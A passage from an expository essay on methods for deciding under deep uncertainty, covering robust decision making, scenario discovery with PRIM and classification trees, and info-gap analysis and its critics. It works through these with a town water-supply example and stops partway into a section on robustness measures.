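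Haasnoot and colleagues suggest choosing two to four preferred routes that reflect different perspectives and keeping them open for as long as possible. In the town, the gardeners might want the small plant early and the pensioners might want to put it off, but both routes begin with the dam and a reserved site. The groups can therefore agree on what to do this year and postpone the rest of the argument until they know more about the river.

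That works only if a later council honors the plan and still has another option to switch to. A developer of superintelligence can change course many times before a launch, but a launch that goes wrong may leave nobody able to change anything. The launch decision therefore needs signposts that people can read beforehand, such as the test results in Bostrom's model, because a signpost that appears afterward may come too late to act on.

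### Whether the approach helps people decide

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) tested one part of the approach in an experiment. They asked people to recommend a fishery management policy that would meet several objectives despite serious uncertainty. All participants used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of options, but some saw the uncertainty as scenarios and the rest saw it as forecasts. In Columbia Climate School's planning-stage description of the project, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the forecast version includes best-estimate probabilities, and scientists disagree about how many fish the stock can sustain.

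The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the group that saw scenarios chose policies that did well over the full range of uncertainty significantly more often. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the attention that group paid to the worst futures.

The researchers originally planned a more ambitious test, in which they would leave the best adaptive policy out of the starting options and see whether scenarios helped people invent it. Both groups explored similarly, so scenarios seem to have affected how people chose policies more than how they searched for them.

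I think this is good evidence that scenarios lead people to robust choices, but only weak evidence that they lead to better ones. Focusing on the worst case makes people more cautious, which isn't always an improvement. Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023) notes that how analysts present information can affect how much people focus on worst cases and how willing they are to pay for protection. The fishery task also gave people their objectives, so it did not test whether parties with opposed values would agree.

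### Hidden probabilities and the analyst's choices

The dam passed in 67 percent of the town's futures, and shares like this follow the mathematical rules for probabilities. They are never negative, the shares of separate groups of futures add up, and the share of all futures is one. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this as a problem for robustness, because the analyst chose the method on the grounds that nobody had reliable probabilities. They think the objection may be answerable.

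The ranges the analyst chooses affect how the policies rank. If she lets the river fall by up to 60 percent instead of 50, the dam passes in only 60 percent of futures and drops behind the large plant. The same thing happens if she keeps the old range but assumes that demand rises exactly in step with the river's decline, as it might in a hotter climate. Her original sample treated the two factors as independent. These choices determine which of the two original policies looks more robust, but the two groups in the town may not notice that she made them.

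Other researchers have found similar effects in more realistic models. Quinn and colleagues, in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, studied the upper Colorado River using historical flows, evidence of flows from before measurements began, and climate projections. Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) report in *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* that the choice of source changed both the robustness scores and the factors that seemed critical. They also cite a study of an imaginary lake in which different sampling methods changed the scores but not the ranking of policies, so the effect doesn't always change the decision.

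Lempert's main reply is that the count of futures was never meant for choosing the policy. In a 2006 passage that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, he and his coauthors wrote that "RDM does not determine the best strategy." The equal sampling is for finding the conditions in which policies fail. The parties then consider how likely those conditions are, once they can see which probabilities would change their choice.

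For the town, the dam passes more often than the large plant as long as the expected fall in river flow is below about 28 percent, if the other assumptions hold. The council then needs to judge only whether the expected fall is above or below 28 percent, which is easier than agreeing on a full forecast. In a 2000 study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert similarly plotted whether a carbon tax alone or a tax with technology subsidies did better, depending on the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that markets would be slow to adopt new technology. The tax with subsidies did better when both probabilities were moderate or large.

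Ciullo and colleagues developed a way to carry out this check without running the model again. They multiply each result by *f*(*x*)/*h*(*x*), where *f* is the probability density a person believes and *h* is the one the analyst sampled from. Suppose a gardener thinks the river is three times as likely to fall by more than 25 percent as by less. The analyst gives the drier futures a weight of 1.5 and the others 0.5, and the dam's share drops to 58 percent. When Ciullo and colleagues applied the method to flood protection on the Po River in Italy, different beliefs about when levees break changed the ranking of the measures.

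I think this is a good answer when everyone's beliefs fall on the same side of the dividing line. If the gardeners expect a fall of 35 percent and the pensioners expect 20, the old disagreement returns, although they now know exactly what they disagree about. Lempert also compares policies across a set of probability distributions and looks for one that does well on average under most of them. But somebody still has to choose the distributions and count them, so the same objection applies to those steps.

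Reweighting also can't help with futures that the analyst never sampled. The town's model assumes that the old wells will always yield 10 million liters a day. If they yielded a fifth less, the adaptive policy, which had met demand in every future, would run short in about 8 percent of them. Lempert proposes letting the parties add futures that reflect their own views and having a computer look for cases that contradict the findings. Robalino and Lempert based their conclusions on only six of their model's thirty uncertain factors, so they ran a search through the others for most of the time they were writing the paper, and it found no plausible counterexample. Such a search can expose badly chosen values within a model, but it can't add a relationship that the analyst left out.

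## Scenario discovery: describing the conditions in which a policy fails

Scenario discovery is a statistical search for the conditions in which a policy fails. The analyst gives a computer a table that records whether one policy passed or failed in each simulated future, and the computer returns a short rule that people can discuss, such as "demand growth above 2 percent and river flow down by more than 10 percent". *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) presents software for this.

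### Coverage, density and interpretability

The rule usually takes the form of a box, which is a set of upper or lower limits on a few uncertain factors. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Suppose a policy fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a box holds 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75 percent, and its density is 150/180, or 83 percent. The box misses 50 failures and includes 30 false alarms. (Like the town's pass rates, the 83 percent is a share of sampled futures and not a probability.)

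A smaller box usually has higher density and lower coverage. Restricting more factors can improve the fit but makes the rule harder to understand. There is no agreed measure of interpretability, so analysts usually count the factors that the box restricts. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) discusses other proxies, including the number of boxes, and cites advice from 1997 to use no more than three or four boxes, each based on two or three uncertainties. But *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) found in two behavioral experiments that users preferred more accurate scenarios.

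### Peeling away the successes

Most analysts find the box with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher introduced in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (1999). PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. At each step, it removes a thin slice from the top or bottom of one factor's range, choosing the slice that leaves a box where failures make up the largest share of the remaining futures. It repeats this until the box reaches a minimum size, such as 5 percent of all futures. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor cut loses few futures.

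In the town, the dam fails in about 333 of 1,000 futures. Suppose each slice contains 10 percent of the futures in the box. Removing the 100 futures with the lowest extra demand would lose no failures, so the share of failures would rise from 33.3 to 37 percent. Removing the 100 futures with the smallest fall in river flow instead would raise it to 36.7 percent. Removing futures with high or low electricity prices would make almost no difference, because the price doesn't affect the dam. The computer therefore removes the low-demand slice. The next three cuts also remove low demand, and the fifth removes futures where the river falls by less than 5 percent. After that, the computer alternates between the two factors. This table shows rounded versions of some of the boxes.

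| Limits of the box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 333 | 100% | 33% |
| Extra demand above 4 million liters a day | 667 | 333 | 100% | 50% |
| Demand above 5 million, river down more than 12.5% | 375 | 292 | 88% | 78% |
| Demand above 5.5 million, river down more than 19% | 260 | 240 | 72% | 92% |
| Demand above 6 million, river down more than 25% | 167 | 167 | 50% | 100% |

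The analyst chooses a box from this sequence. If the council wants a warning of most shortages, she might choose the box with 88 percent coverage and accept some false alarms. If it wants to know when a shortage is certain, she would choose the last box. The computer can also test whether adding slices back to a finished box improves it. She can then set aside the futures inside the box and run the search again to describe the failures that the box misses.

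In 2010, Bryant and Lempert applied PRIM to a proposal for the United States to get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine factors, including the yield of biofuel crops and the cost of turning them into fuel, and looked for conditions in which the policy would be unacceptably expensive. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on their data, which contain 89 failures in 882 futures. One box holds 45 futures, all failures, so its density is 100 percent and its coverage is 51 percent. But it restricts six of the nine factors, which is probably too many for a policy discussion. An analyst could instead choose an earlier box in PRIM's sequence, which would restrict fewer factors but include some futures in which the policy doesn't fail.

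### Diagonal boundaries and classification trees

The dam fails whenever extra demand exceeds 8 million liters multiplied by the share of river flow that remains. On a chart of demand against river flow, this boundary is diagonal, but a box has horizontal and vertical sides, so a single box with no false alarms covers only half of the failures. The analyst could raise coverage to 75 percent by adding two boxes, but the council would then have three rules to remember. One added box would cover extra demand above 7 million liters with river flow down more than 12.5 percent, and the other would cover extra demand above 5 million liters with river flow down more than 37.5 percent.

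In 2013 Dalal and colleagues handled diagonal boundaries by rotating the data before running PRIM. The resulting limits apply to weighted sums of factors, which are harder to explain than single factors. In the town example, the analyst could instead define one new factor, the dam's yield minus the extra demand. The policy fails exactly when this factor is below zero, but she must already know that failure depends on this difference.

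The main alternative to PRIM is a classification tree, usually built with CART. CART splits the futures into two groups at the limit that best separates failures from successes, then splits each group again. It measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. A group that is half failures has an impurity of 0.5, and a group with only one outcome has an impurity of zero. CART doesn't need an analyst to choose the boxes, but it often produces many of them.

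To compare the methods, ter Horst and colleagues made up two failure regions with blurred edges, a tilted rectangle and a barbell, and sampled 10,000 points for each. They also tested an oblique tree, which can split the data along diagonal lines.

| Method | Tilted rectangle | Barbell |
|---|---|---|
| PRIM | 1 box, coverage 79%, density 80% | 2 boxes, coverage 68%, density 93% |
| CART | 3 boxes, coverage 70%, density 86% | 4 boxes, coverage 77%, density 90% |
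| Oblique tree | 2 regions, coverage 80%, density 84% | 1 region, coverage 88%, density 79% |

They conclude that PRIM is still the best choice. On the rectangle, the oblique tree scored slightly higher on both coverage and density, so the conclusion depends on how much the tree's extra complexity matters. Even its single region for the barbell needed four inequalities, each on a weighted sum of the factors. Two two-dimensional shapes are also a narrow test for a method that analysts use with dozens of factors.

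### Categories and several kinds of outcome

Some uncertain factors are categorical, such as which of six growth forecasts comes true. PRIM can't take a thin slice from a category, so it has to remove the whole category. Because large cuts can raise the share of failures quickly, the basic method chooses them too often. One remedy is to divide the gain by the number of futures removed. If removing a category of 300 futures raises the share of failures by nine points, and removing a slice of 50 raises it by two, PRIM removes the slice first because it gains more per future.

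*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) tested this remedy on a model of the European energy system with 46 factors and 20,000 futures. The remedy gave better coverage and density than the basic method, but made almost no difference when all the factors were continuous. It is now the default in the most widely used software.

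Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also looked at outcomes that don't divide into pass and fail. An earlier project had sorted 286 runs of a world economic model into five classes, according to how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to climate change, with a sixth class for the rest. Running PRIM separately for each of the five produced a short description of each, although one description covered only 13 of its 28 runs. A version of PRIM that used Gini impurity to handle all the classes together failed to describe one of them. CART divided the runs among 15 boxes. They found that no method was clearly best and suggest combining the insights from all three.

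### Whether the box would survive a new sample

PRIM chooses limits that fit the sampled futures, so some limits may reflect chance. Bryant and Lempert proposed repeating the search on random subsets of the futures and counting how often each factor reappears. They also proposed a "quasi p-value", which estimates how likely a limit is to have arisen by chance. Suppose the box with 180 futures and 150 failures includes a limit on the electricity price, and dropping that limit would give 200 futures with 164 failures, lowering the density only from 83 to 82 percent. A random 180 futures with an 82 percent failure rate would contain at least 150 failures more than a third of the time, so the price limit may well be due to chance. If dropping a limit on demand would lower the density to 60 percent, the probability of getting at least 150 failures by chance would be far below one in a million,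 and the analyst should keep that limit.

Even a density of 100 percent is uncertain when the box contains few futures. If all 45 futures in a box are failures, the true failure rate there could still be as low as about 94 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. It could be even lower, because the computer chose the box for its high density. A fairer test, called cross-validation, draws the box using some of the futures and measures its density on the others. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (2015) adapts this test to peeling methods for survival data.

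Other researchers try to make the search itself more reliable. In *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) ran PRIM on many randomized versions of the data and combined the results. The slides for *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) describe an evolutionary search that uses quasi p-values to rule out limits that could be due to chance. This search did slightly better than an improved version of PRIM but needed much more computation. Bonham (2023) notes in *Empowering Participatory Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that more flexible methods aren't always more accurate.

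Even a box that passes these tests depends on how large a shortage counts as failure. If the gardeners could tolerate a shortage of 1 million liters a day, the dam would fail in about 188 futures instead of 333. The largest box with no false alarms would then begin at 6.5 million liters of extra demand and a 31 percent fall in the river, instead of 6 million and 25 percent.

### A separate search for each party

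People with different values set different thresholds, so the same policy fails them in different futures. The large desalination plant fails the gardeners when extra demand exceeds 7 million liters a day, and fails the pensioners when electricity costs more than 25 cents. If the analyst runs a separate search for each group, she gets two simple rules, each with 100 percent coverage and density. If she instead counts a future as a failure when the plant fails either group, the price rule alone covers two thirds of the failures with no false alarms, so she might stop there and miss the gardeners' problem.

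In 2016, Shortridge and Guikema compared ways to include several objectives in scenario discovery, using a model of the Lake Tana basin in Ethiopia, where climate and environmental change could affect several planned water projects. They found that the method could change which failure conditions the analysis identified. Merging the objectives into one utility score could hide how those conditions affected each part of the system. Searching separately for each objective showed more clearly which uncertainties threatened it, and so what planners might fix or study further.

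People who share an objective can still need separate searches. Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues modeled hundreds of water users on the upper Colorado River in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests* (2020). They varied 14 factors in 1,000 combinations and generated ten 105-year river records for each. They then judged every user against 100 thresholds, pairing each of ten shortage sizes with each of ten frequencies.

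One of these pass marks allowed users to have a shortage of at least 10 percent of demand in up to 80 percent of years. An irrigator with a medium-priority water right met it in 16 percent of the futures, depending mainly on when the snow melted and how much water flowed in wet years. An irrigator with a low-priority right met it in 60 percent, depending mainly on the flows in wet and dry years. Priority alone therefore didn't determine who was safer. A user's place on the river also matters, because a small stream may carry too little water to supply even a high-priority right.

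The medium-priority irrigator's result also changed with the definition of success. When success meant having shortages of at least 80 percent of demand in no more than 20 percent of years, the irrigator succeeded in 52 percent of futures, and the flow in dry years became the most important factor. Hadjimichael and colleagues therefore warn against using one standard for a whole group such as "agriculture".

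Instead of boxes, they used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success for each combination of factors. The boundary between success and failure can then be diagonal, and each party can choose how much risk to accept. A cautious farmer might consider conditions safe only if the chance of success is at least 90 percent, while a bolder one might accept 60 percent.

An analyst can also search for conditions that produce different winners and losers, without asking each group for a threshold. Jafino and Kwakkel (2021), in *A novel concurrent approach for multiclass scenario discovery using Multivariate Regression Trees*, compared two ways of doing this for farm profits in different parts of Vietnam's Mekong Delta. One first grouped simulations with similar patterns of inequality, then looked for the conditions that produced each group. The other used a single tree to find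 the patterns and their conditions together. Both separated the patterns about equally well. The single tree separated the conditions significantly better, but it divided them into more regions, which made it harder to draw lessons for policy.

*Accounting for multisectoral dynamics in supporting equitable adaptation planning* (Jafino, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2021), a companion study of the delta's rice farms, found that the pattern of inequality depended on both outside conditions and the choice of policy. Someone who gives priority to the worst off therefore needs to know which farmers would be worst off in each future, and an average over all farmers can't show this.

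Separate searches can also help identify a compromise. The town's adaptive policy fails only the pensioners, and only when the town adds the small plant and electricity costs more than about 23 cents. If a supplier offered a fixed price below that, the council could protect the pensioners without asking the gardeners to pay the excess. But when a policy fails someone in every future, as waiting did for the 85-year-old in the launch example, the box contains all the futures and has no limits.

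### Conditions the model leaves out

Scenario discovery can only find limits on factors that the analyst varied. If a model of an AI launch contains no rival developers, no box will include a condition about them, even if a rival is the most likely reason for the policy to fail. High coverage doesn't reduce this problem, because coverage is calculated only from failures that the model can produce.

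A model can also produce failures that people would avoid in reality. The Colorado model doesn't let cities buy more water rights when their demand grows, so some of the shortages it predicts might never happen. Poor data can affect the results too. *Robust decision making in data scarce contexts* (Shortridge, Guikema and Zaitchik, 2017) examines the limits of data and models in planning infrastructure under climate change.

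A box also leaves out how a failure develops. Two futures with the same average river flow could have different droughts, one short and severe and the other lasting for decades, and a farmer might survive only one of them. *Exploratory Modeling for Understanding Water Scarcity in Coupled Human-Natural Systems* (Hadjimichael, 2026) extends the search to storylines, which describe how events lead to a shortage. An analyst needs that order of events to choose signposts for an adaptive policy.

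## Info-gap analysis: how wrong an estimate can be before a policy fails

In info-gap analysis, the analyst starts with one best estimate and asks how far the truth could be from it before a policy stops being good enough. RDM and scenario discovery instead use futures spread over the whole range of every uncertain factor. The "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to choose reliably.

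Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, gives two reasons to expect large errors. First, people change their behavior when they learn something new, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow. Second, past data can't prove that the future will resemble the past. He therefore distrusts probability distributions as well as single forecasts, especially for rare events, which are often the ones a decision maker most wants to avoid.

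### A model, a requirement and a family of sets

Suppose a city is choosing between two ways to supply water. Option A would take 100 units a day from a river and 30 from deep wells. Option B would take 30 from the river and 85 from a recycling plant. If the river flows as expected, A supplies 130 units and B supplies 115. The model consists of two formulas for the daily supply when the river delivers a fraction *x* less than expected: 130 − 100*x* for A and 115 − 30*x* for B.

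The requirement is the lowest result the decision maker will accept, such as 110 units a day. It serves the same purpose as the acceptability threshold in RDM.

The analyst then describes the uncertainty with a family of nested sets, each of which contains all the smaller ones. A number *h*, the horizon of uncertainty, determines how wide a set is. For the river, the set at horizon *h* is

*U*(*h*) = { *x* : −*h* ≤ *x* ≤ *h* }

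At a horizon of zero, the set contains only the estimate. At 0.1 it contains every flow within 10 percent of the estimate, and at 0.2 every flow within 20 percent. The analyst doesn't have to know how large the error could be, and she doesn't treat any flow in a set as more likely than another. The estimate can also be a curve or a probability distribution, in which case each set contains the curves or distributions within a certain distance of it.

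### The robustness function and crossing curves

A policy's robustness is the largest horizon at which it still meets the requirement in every case inside the set. If *R*(*q*, *u*) is the result of policy *q* when the uncertain factors have the values *u*, and *r* is the requirement, then

*ĥ*(*q*, *r*) = max { *h* : *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *r* for every *u* in *U*(*h*) }

In the city, the worst case at horizon *h* is that the river delivers a fraction *h* less water than expected. Option A then supplies 130 − 100*h*, which equals the requirement *r* when *h* is (130 − *r*)/100. Option B supplies 115 − 30*h*, which equals *r* when *h* is (115 − *r*)/30.

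| Required supply | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 108.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

If the city needs 110 units, A is more robust, because it can tolerate a 20 percent shortfall in the river and B can tolerate only 17 percent. B is more robust if the city can manage with 100, since it can then tolerate a 50 percent shortfall, compared with 30 percent for A. On a graph of robustness against the requirement, the two curves cross at about 108.6 units. The better choice depends on how much the city needs, even though the engineers' estimate and model stay the same.

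An option has no robustness when the requirement equals its predicted result. A, for example, supplies 130 units only if the river does at least as well as the engineers expect. An analyst who picks the option with the best prediction will choose A for every requirement, without considering how quickly its advantage disappears when the prediction is wrong.

Ben-Haim calls the change of choice a "preference reversal" and uses it to analyze what he calls the innovation dilemma. In this dilemma, a new technology looks better than the familiar one but is much more uncertain, and a critical need has to be met either way. He advises keeping the familiar technology if it would reliably meet the need, and choosing the new one, despite its uncertainty, if the familiar one clearly wouldn't. He still introduced the theory this way in a lecture, *Info-Gap Theory* (2025).

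Ben-Haim's approach follows the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means seeking a good enough result rather than the best possible one. He argues that people often want this even when they talk about maximizing. A stockbroker may promise to maximize a client's wealth, but boast at the end of the year of having beaten other brokers. The owner of a firm may want it to last as long as possible, but be satisfied with confidence that it will last another 40 years.

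### Opportuneness

The river might also deliver more than the engineers expect. The opportuneness function measures how wrong the estimate would have to be, in the favorable direction, for a policy to reach a hoped-for windfall *w*:

*β̂*(*q*, *w*) = min { *h* : *R*(*q*, *u*) ≥ *w* for at least one *u* in *U*(*h*) }

A smaller number is better here because the river's flow doesn't have to exceed the estimate by as much. To supply 150 units, A requires a flow 20 percent above the estimate, while B requires more than twice the estimate. A city that requires 100 units but hopes for 150 therefore has a reason to prefer B, which protects it better against a shortage, and a reason to prefer A, which gives it a better chance of a surplus.

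The theory has no rule for weighing robustness against opportuneness, so the decision maker has to choose the balance. People who are comfortable now may care mostly about robustness, while people who are badly off may be more interested in the windfall because, as Lempert and colleagues wrote, a missed chance can be the real failure.

Info-gap analysis also lets each party set its own requirement. Suppose farmers need the city to supply 110 units and householders need only 100. The farmers will prefer A and the householders B. An even mix of the two schemes would supply 122.5 units and lose 65 for each unit of horizon. Its robustness is 0.19 for the farmers, almost as high as A's, and 0.35 for the householders, which is higher than A's but well below B's 0.50. The two groups can discuss this compromise without agreeing on probabilities, although they need to agree on the estimate.

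### Sniedovich's criticism: maximin under another name

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. He calls it a "voodoo decision theory" and asked Australian research centers three times to reconsider their use of it, most recently in *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion* (2013). He was still reviewing Ben-Haim's work in *Review 2-2022* (2022).

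One of his arguments is that info-gap robustness is a form of Wald's maximin rule, which selects the policy with the best worst case. The city's options show why. If the analyst fixes the horizon at 0.20, the worst case is 110 units for A and 109 for B, so maximin selects A. At 0.30 the worst cases are 100 and 106, so maximin selects B. The analyst can use the same curves of worst-case supply for either method. With maximin she chooses a horizon and finds the highest supply she can guarantee, and with info-gap she chooses a supply and finds the largest horizon at which she can guarantee it.

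*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) compared ways to decide how many animals to test for disease, and reached a similar result for a general class of problems. It proved that, under mild conditions, the info-gap solution is the same as that of a maximin rule for sets of probability distributions, applied at the matching horizon.

Ben-Haim accepts that info-gap and maximin are related but denies that they are the same. In a passage from his 2010 book, quoted by Sniedovich (2010) in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, he writes that info-gap analysts can choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". Maximin requires analysts to specify a worst case, which is often unknown.

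Sniedovich is right that info-gap's robustness model is mathematically equivalent to a maximin model, but this mainly undermines the claim that the theory is new. The equivalence alone is no reason to avoid the method. A water manager may know how much water a city needs without knowing how wrong a river forecast could be, and info-gap analysis lets her start with the city's needs.

### Sniedovich's criticism: a local test around a poor estimate

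His other, more damaging argument is that the analyst tests a policy only near the estimate and stops at the first failure, even though info-gap theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich (2011), in a later entry of *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, compares the possible values to the points on a page. If nobody knows where on the page the truth lies, a policy that works within 12 centimeters of the middle may still fail nearly everywhere else. Another policy might fail at one spot near the middle and work over the rest of the page. Engineers have long used this kind of measure, called the "radius of stability", to study small disturbances around a value they know well.

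The town from the earlier sections gives a less extreme example. The estimate is the midpoint of each factor's range: a 25 percent fall in the river, 5 million liters of extra demand and electricity at 20 cents. The sets widen in proportion to these ranges, so that a horizon of 1 covers all the futures in the RDM analysis. A policy must prevent any shortage and cost at most $8 million a year.

At horizon *h*, the dam may yield as little as 6 − 2*h* million liters, and demand may be as high as 5 + 3*h*. These are equal when *h* is 0.20. The large plant exceeds the cost limit when electricity reaches 25 cents, which is halfway from the estimate to the top of the range, so its robustness is 0.50. Building the dam now and adding a small plant if needed exceeds the limit at about 23.3 cents.

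| Policy | Info-gap robustness | Share of futures in which it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Dam | 0.20 | 67% |
| Large plant | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| Dam now, small plant if needed | 0.33 | 78% |

The large plant has the highest robustness but passes in the smallest share of futures. The dam's low score comes from a single point, where the river has fallen by 30 percent and demand has risen to 5.6 million liters. The set that reaches this point covers 4 percent of the combinations of river flow and demand. The dam passes in about two-thirds of the other 96 percent, but this has no effect on its robustness. Sniedovich calls such ignored regions a "No Man's Land" in another of his 2011 reviews.

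The scores also depend heavily on the estimate. If the analyst expects electricity to cost 24 cents instead of 20, the large plant's robustness drops to 0.10. The adaptive policy's robustness drops to zero, because it already costs slightly more than $8 million at the new estimate. The dam is still at 0.20, so it goes from last place to first. The shares in the right-hand column stay the same, since they depend on the ranges and not on the estimate. (They have their own weakness, because the analyst can change them by widening a range.)

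### What Hayes and colleagues found

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory*, reviewed how ecologists had used the method. They advised ecologists and environmental managers not to use it by default under severe uncertainty, and named four concerns: its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local analysis, arbitrary choices in how the sets widen, and its ad hoc use of plausibility.

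The third concern applies to the town too. The analyst has to decide how fast the range of electricity prices widens compared with the ranges for river flow and demand. If she makes it widen three times as fast, the large plant's robustness falls from 0.50 to 0.17, below the dam's, even though neither the plant nor the estimate has changed. The horizon combines liters, percentages and cents into one number, so someone has to choose how to scale them relative to each other, and the theory doesn't determine that choice.

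Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists had used the method almost entirely for uncertainty about the numbers in a model, and had typically ignored uncertainty about the model's structure and about how the numbers depend on one another, which can be just as severe. The dam's score, for example, assumes low river flow and high demand can occur together. If droughts drove people away, so that demand fell exactly in step with river flow, the dam would pass everywhere in the range and its robustness would rise from 0.20 to 1.

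Their concern about plausibility is central to the dispute, because an analyst who has no idea how likely different values are has no reason to focus on those near the estimate. Some users of the method have therefore assumed that likelihood falls with distance from the estimate. In a 2009 paper on flood risk that Sniedovich quotes, Jim Hall and a coauthor wrote that values become "increasingly unlikely" as they move away from it. A local test makes sense under that assumption, but the assumption is a claim about likelihood, which the theory was supposed to avoid. Hayes and colleagues call the use of plausibility "incompatible with the theory's core premise", in a passage reproduced in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013).

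The assumption makes a large difference in the town. Suppose each factor is most likely to be at the midpoint of its range, and the probability falls steadily to zero at the ends. If the factors are independent, the large plant has about an 83 percent chance of passing, compared with 74 percent for the dam, and nearly ties with the adaptive policy. If all values in the ranges are equally likely, the dam is more likely to pass than the plant. Info-gap analysis ranks the plant and the dam correctly if the truth is probably close to the estimate, but under deep uncertainty people disagree about whether it is.

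### Ben-Haim's case for robustness as a good bet

Ben-Haim replies that a robust policy is often also the policy most likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. In the city's case, option A supplies 110 units whenever the river falls short by no more than 20 percent, while option B does so only for shortfalls of up to 17 percent. Any flow that is enough for B is therefore enough for A, so A is at least as likely to meet the requirement, whatever the probabilities are. The same reasoning favors B when the requirement is 100.

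This works because one uncertain factor threatens both options in the same direction. In the town, by contrast, dry weather threatens the dam and expensive electricity threatens the plant, so neither policy passes in all the futures where the other does. The more robust policy may then be less likely to succeed. Ben-Haim cites proofs that the connection between robustness and likelihood of success holds in a wide range of applications, but an analyst has to check whether her problem is among them.

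He also cites studies that found info-gap strategies in how animals look for food and in financial markets, where competition would soon eliminate those who made bad bets. But animals and traders make similar decisions repeatedly and suffer quickly from their errors. The evidence is much weaker for a decision that people make once, such as whether to launch a superintelligent system.

He also replies that every method depends on some model that may be wrong. He compares someone who refuses to act on an imperfect estimate to John Locke's man who starves in his chair because he has no wings to fly. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but Sniedovich's complaint is that the analyst could test the policy across the whole range and doesn't. His complaint remains valid where a range is available and the computer can cover it, as in the town.

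Sniedovich's criticism is weaker when people have good reason to think the estimate is roughly right, or when one factor dominates. It is also weaker for a policy with high robustness, because the sets have no upper limit and a large enough horizon includes values far from the estimate. In the city, a robustness of 0.83 covers nearly everything that could happen to the river short of its drying up. But a score of 0.20 gives no information about what happens at 0.30, and a high score measures safety only relative to the estimate and the chosen widths. Hayes and colleagues ask future users to explain why the technique should work in their case, which seems reasonable.

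### A comparison with RDM

Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both methods to the same decision about greenhouse gas emissions in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012). Hall was an experienced user of info-gap analysis, and Lempert had helped develop RDM. The team compared emission paths for a case where warming might trigger an abrupt change in the climate at an unknown point, and policymakers could learn more over time.

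Their model was a version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In their version, the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north can collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passes an uncertain level. According to Sniedovich's review of a draft, the comparison covered four strategies and 2,662 futures, each a combination of four uncertain factors. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012) also used DICE to compare decision rules in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*

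The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. Hall and colleagues trace the differences to the order of the steps, the treatment of gains and losses, and the handling of imprecise probabilities. An info-gap analyst needs an estimate before calculating robustness, while an RDM analyst can run all the futures first and consider probabilities at the end. Info-gap analysis also has separate measures for unwelcome surprises (robustness) and welcome ones (opportuneness). RDM studies often use regret instead, which compares each policy with the best one available in the same future.

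Sniedovich objected that four strategies in 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, so the researchers could have checked every future and didn't need a local test. He also complained that he couldn't check the results because the draft didn't give the formula for the rewards. He seems right about the size of the problem, although running RDM on the same futures did provide a broader test. The draft also claimed less for both methods than Ben-Haim usually claims for his. It described them as ways to show decision makers the trade-offs and said that neither gives a strict ranking.

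On other problems the two methods could disagree more sharply. An info-gap analyst tests each policy under the worst conditions at each horizon, while an RDM analyst samples harsh, ordinary and favorable conditions together. A policy that does badly only when everything goes wrong at once can therefore look fragile in an info-gap analysis and robust in an RDM analysis. Such a disagreement gives planners who use both methods a reason to examine how they designed each analysis.

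Info-gap analysis often needs fewer model runs than RDM. If the analyst knows which direction is bad for each factor, she needs only one run per policy at each horizon, even with thirty factors. She can use these runs to see how quickly each policy's guaranteed result gets worse, then use RDM's larger sample to find out whether the worst case is an isolated point or part of a large region of failure. In the town, the second step would show the council that the dam fails over a third of the range, and scenario discovery would describe where.

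## How the measure of robustness changes the answer

After running every policy in every future, an analyst has to turn each policy's results into one score, using a formula that planners call a robustness measure. Info-gap robustness is one such measure, but it depends on an estimate, while the five below use only the results from the sampled futures.

### Five formulas

Let *f*(*x*, *s*) be the result of policy *x* in future *s*, where higher is better, and let *n* be the number of futures. If *y* stands for any available policy, the regret of policy *x* in future *s* is

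*D*(*x*, *s*) = max over *y* of *f*(*y*, *s*) − *f*(*x*, *s*)

| Measure | In words | In symbols | Choose the policy with |
|---|---|---|---|
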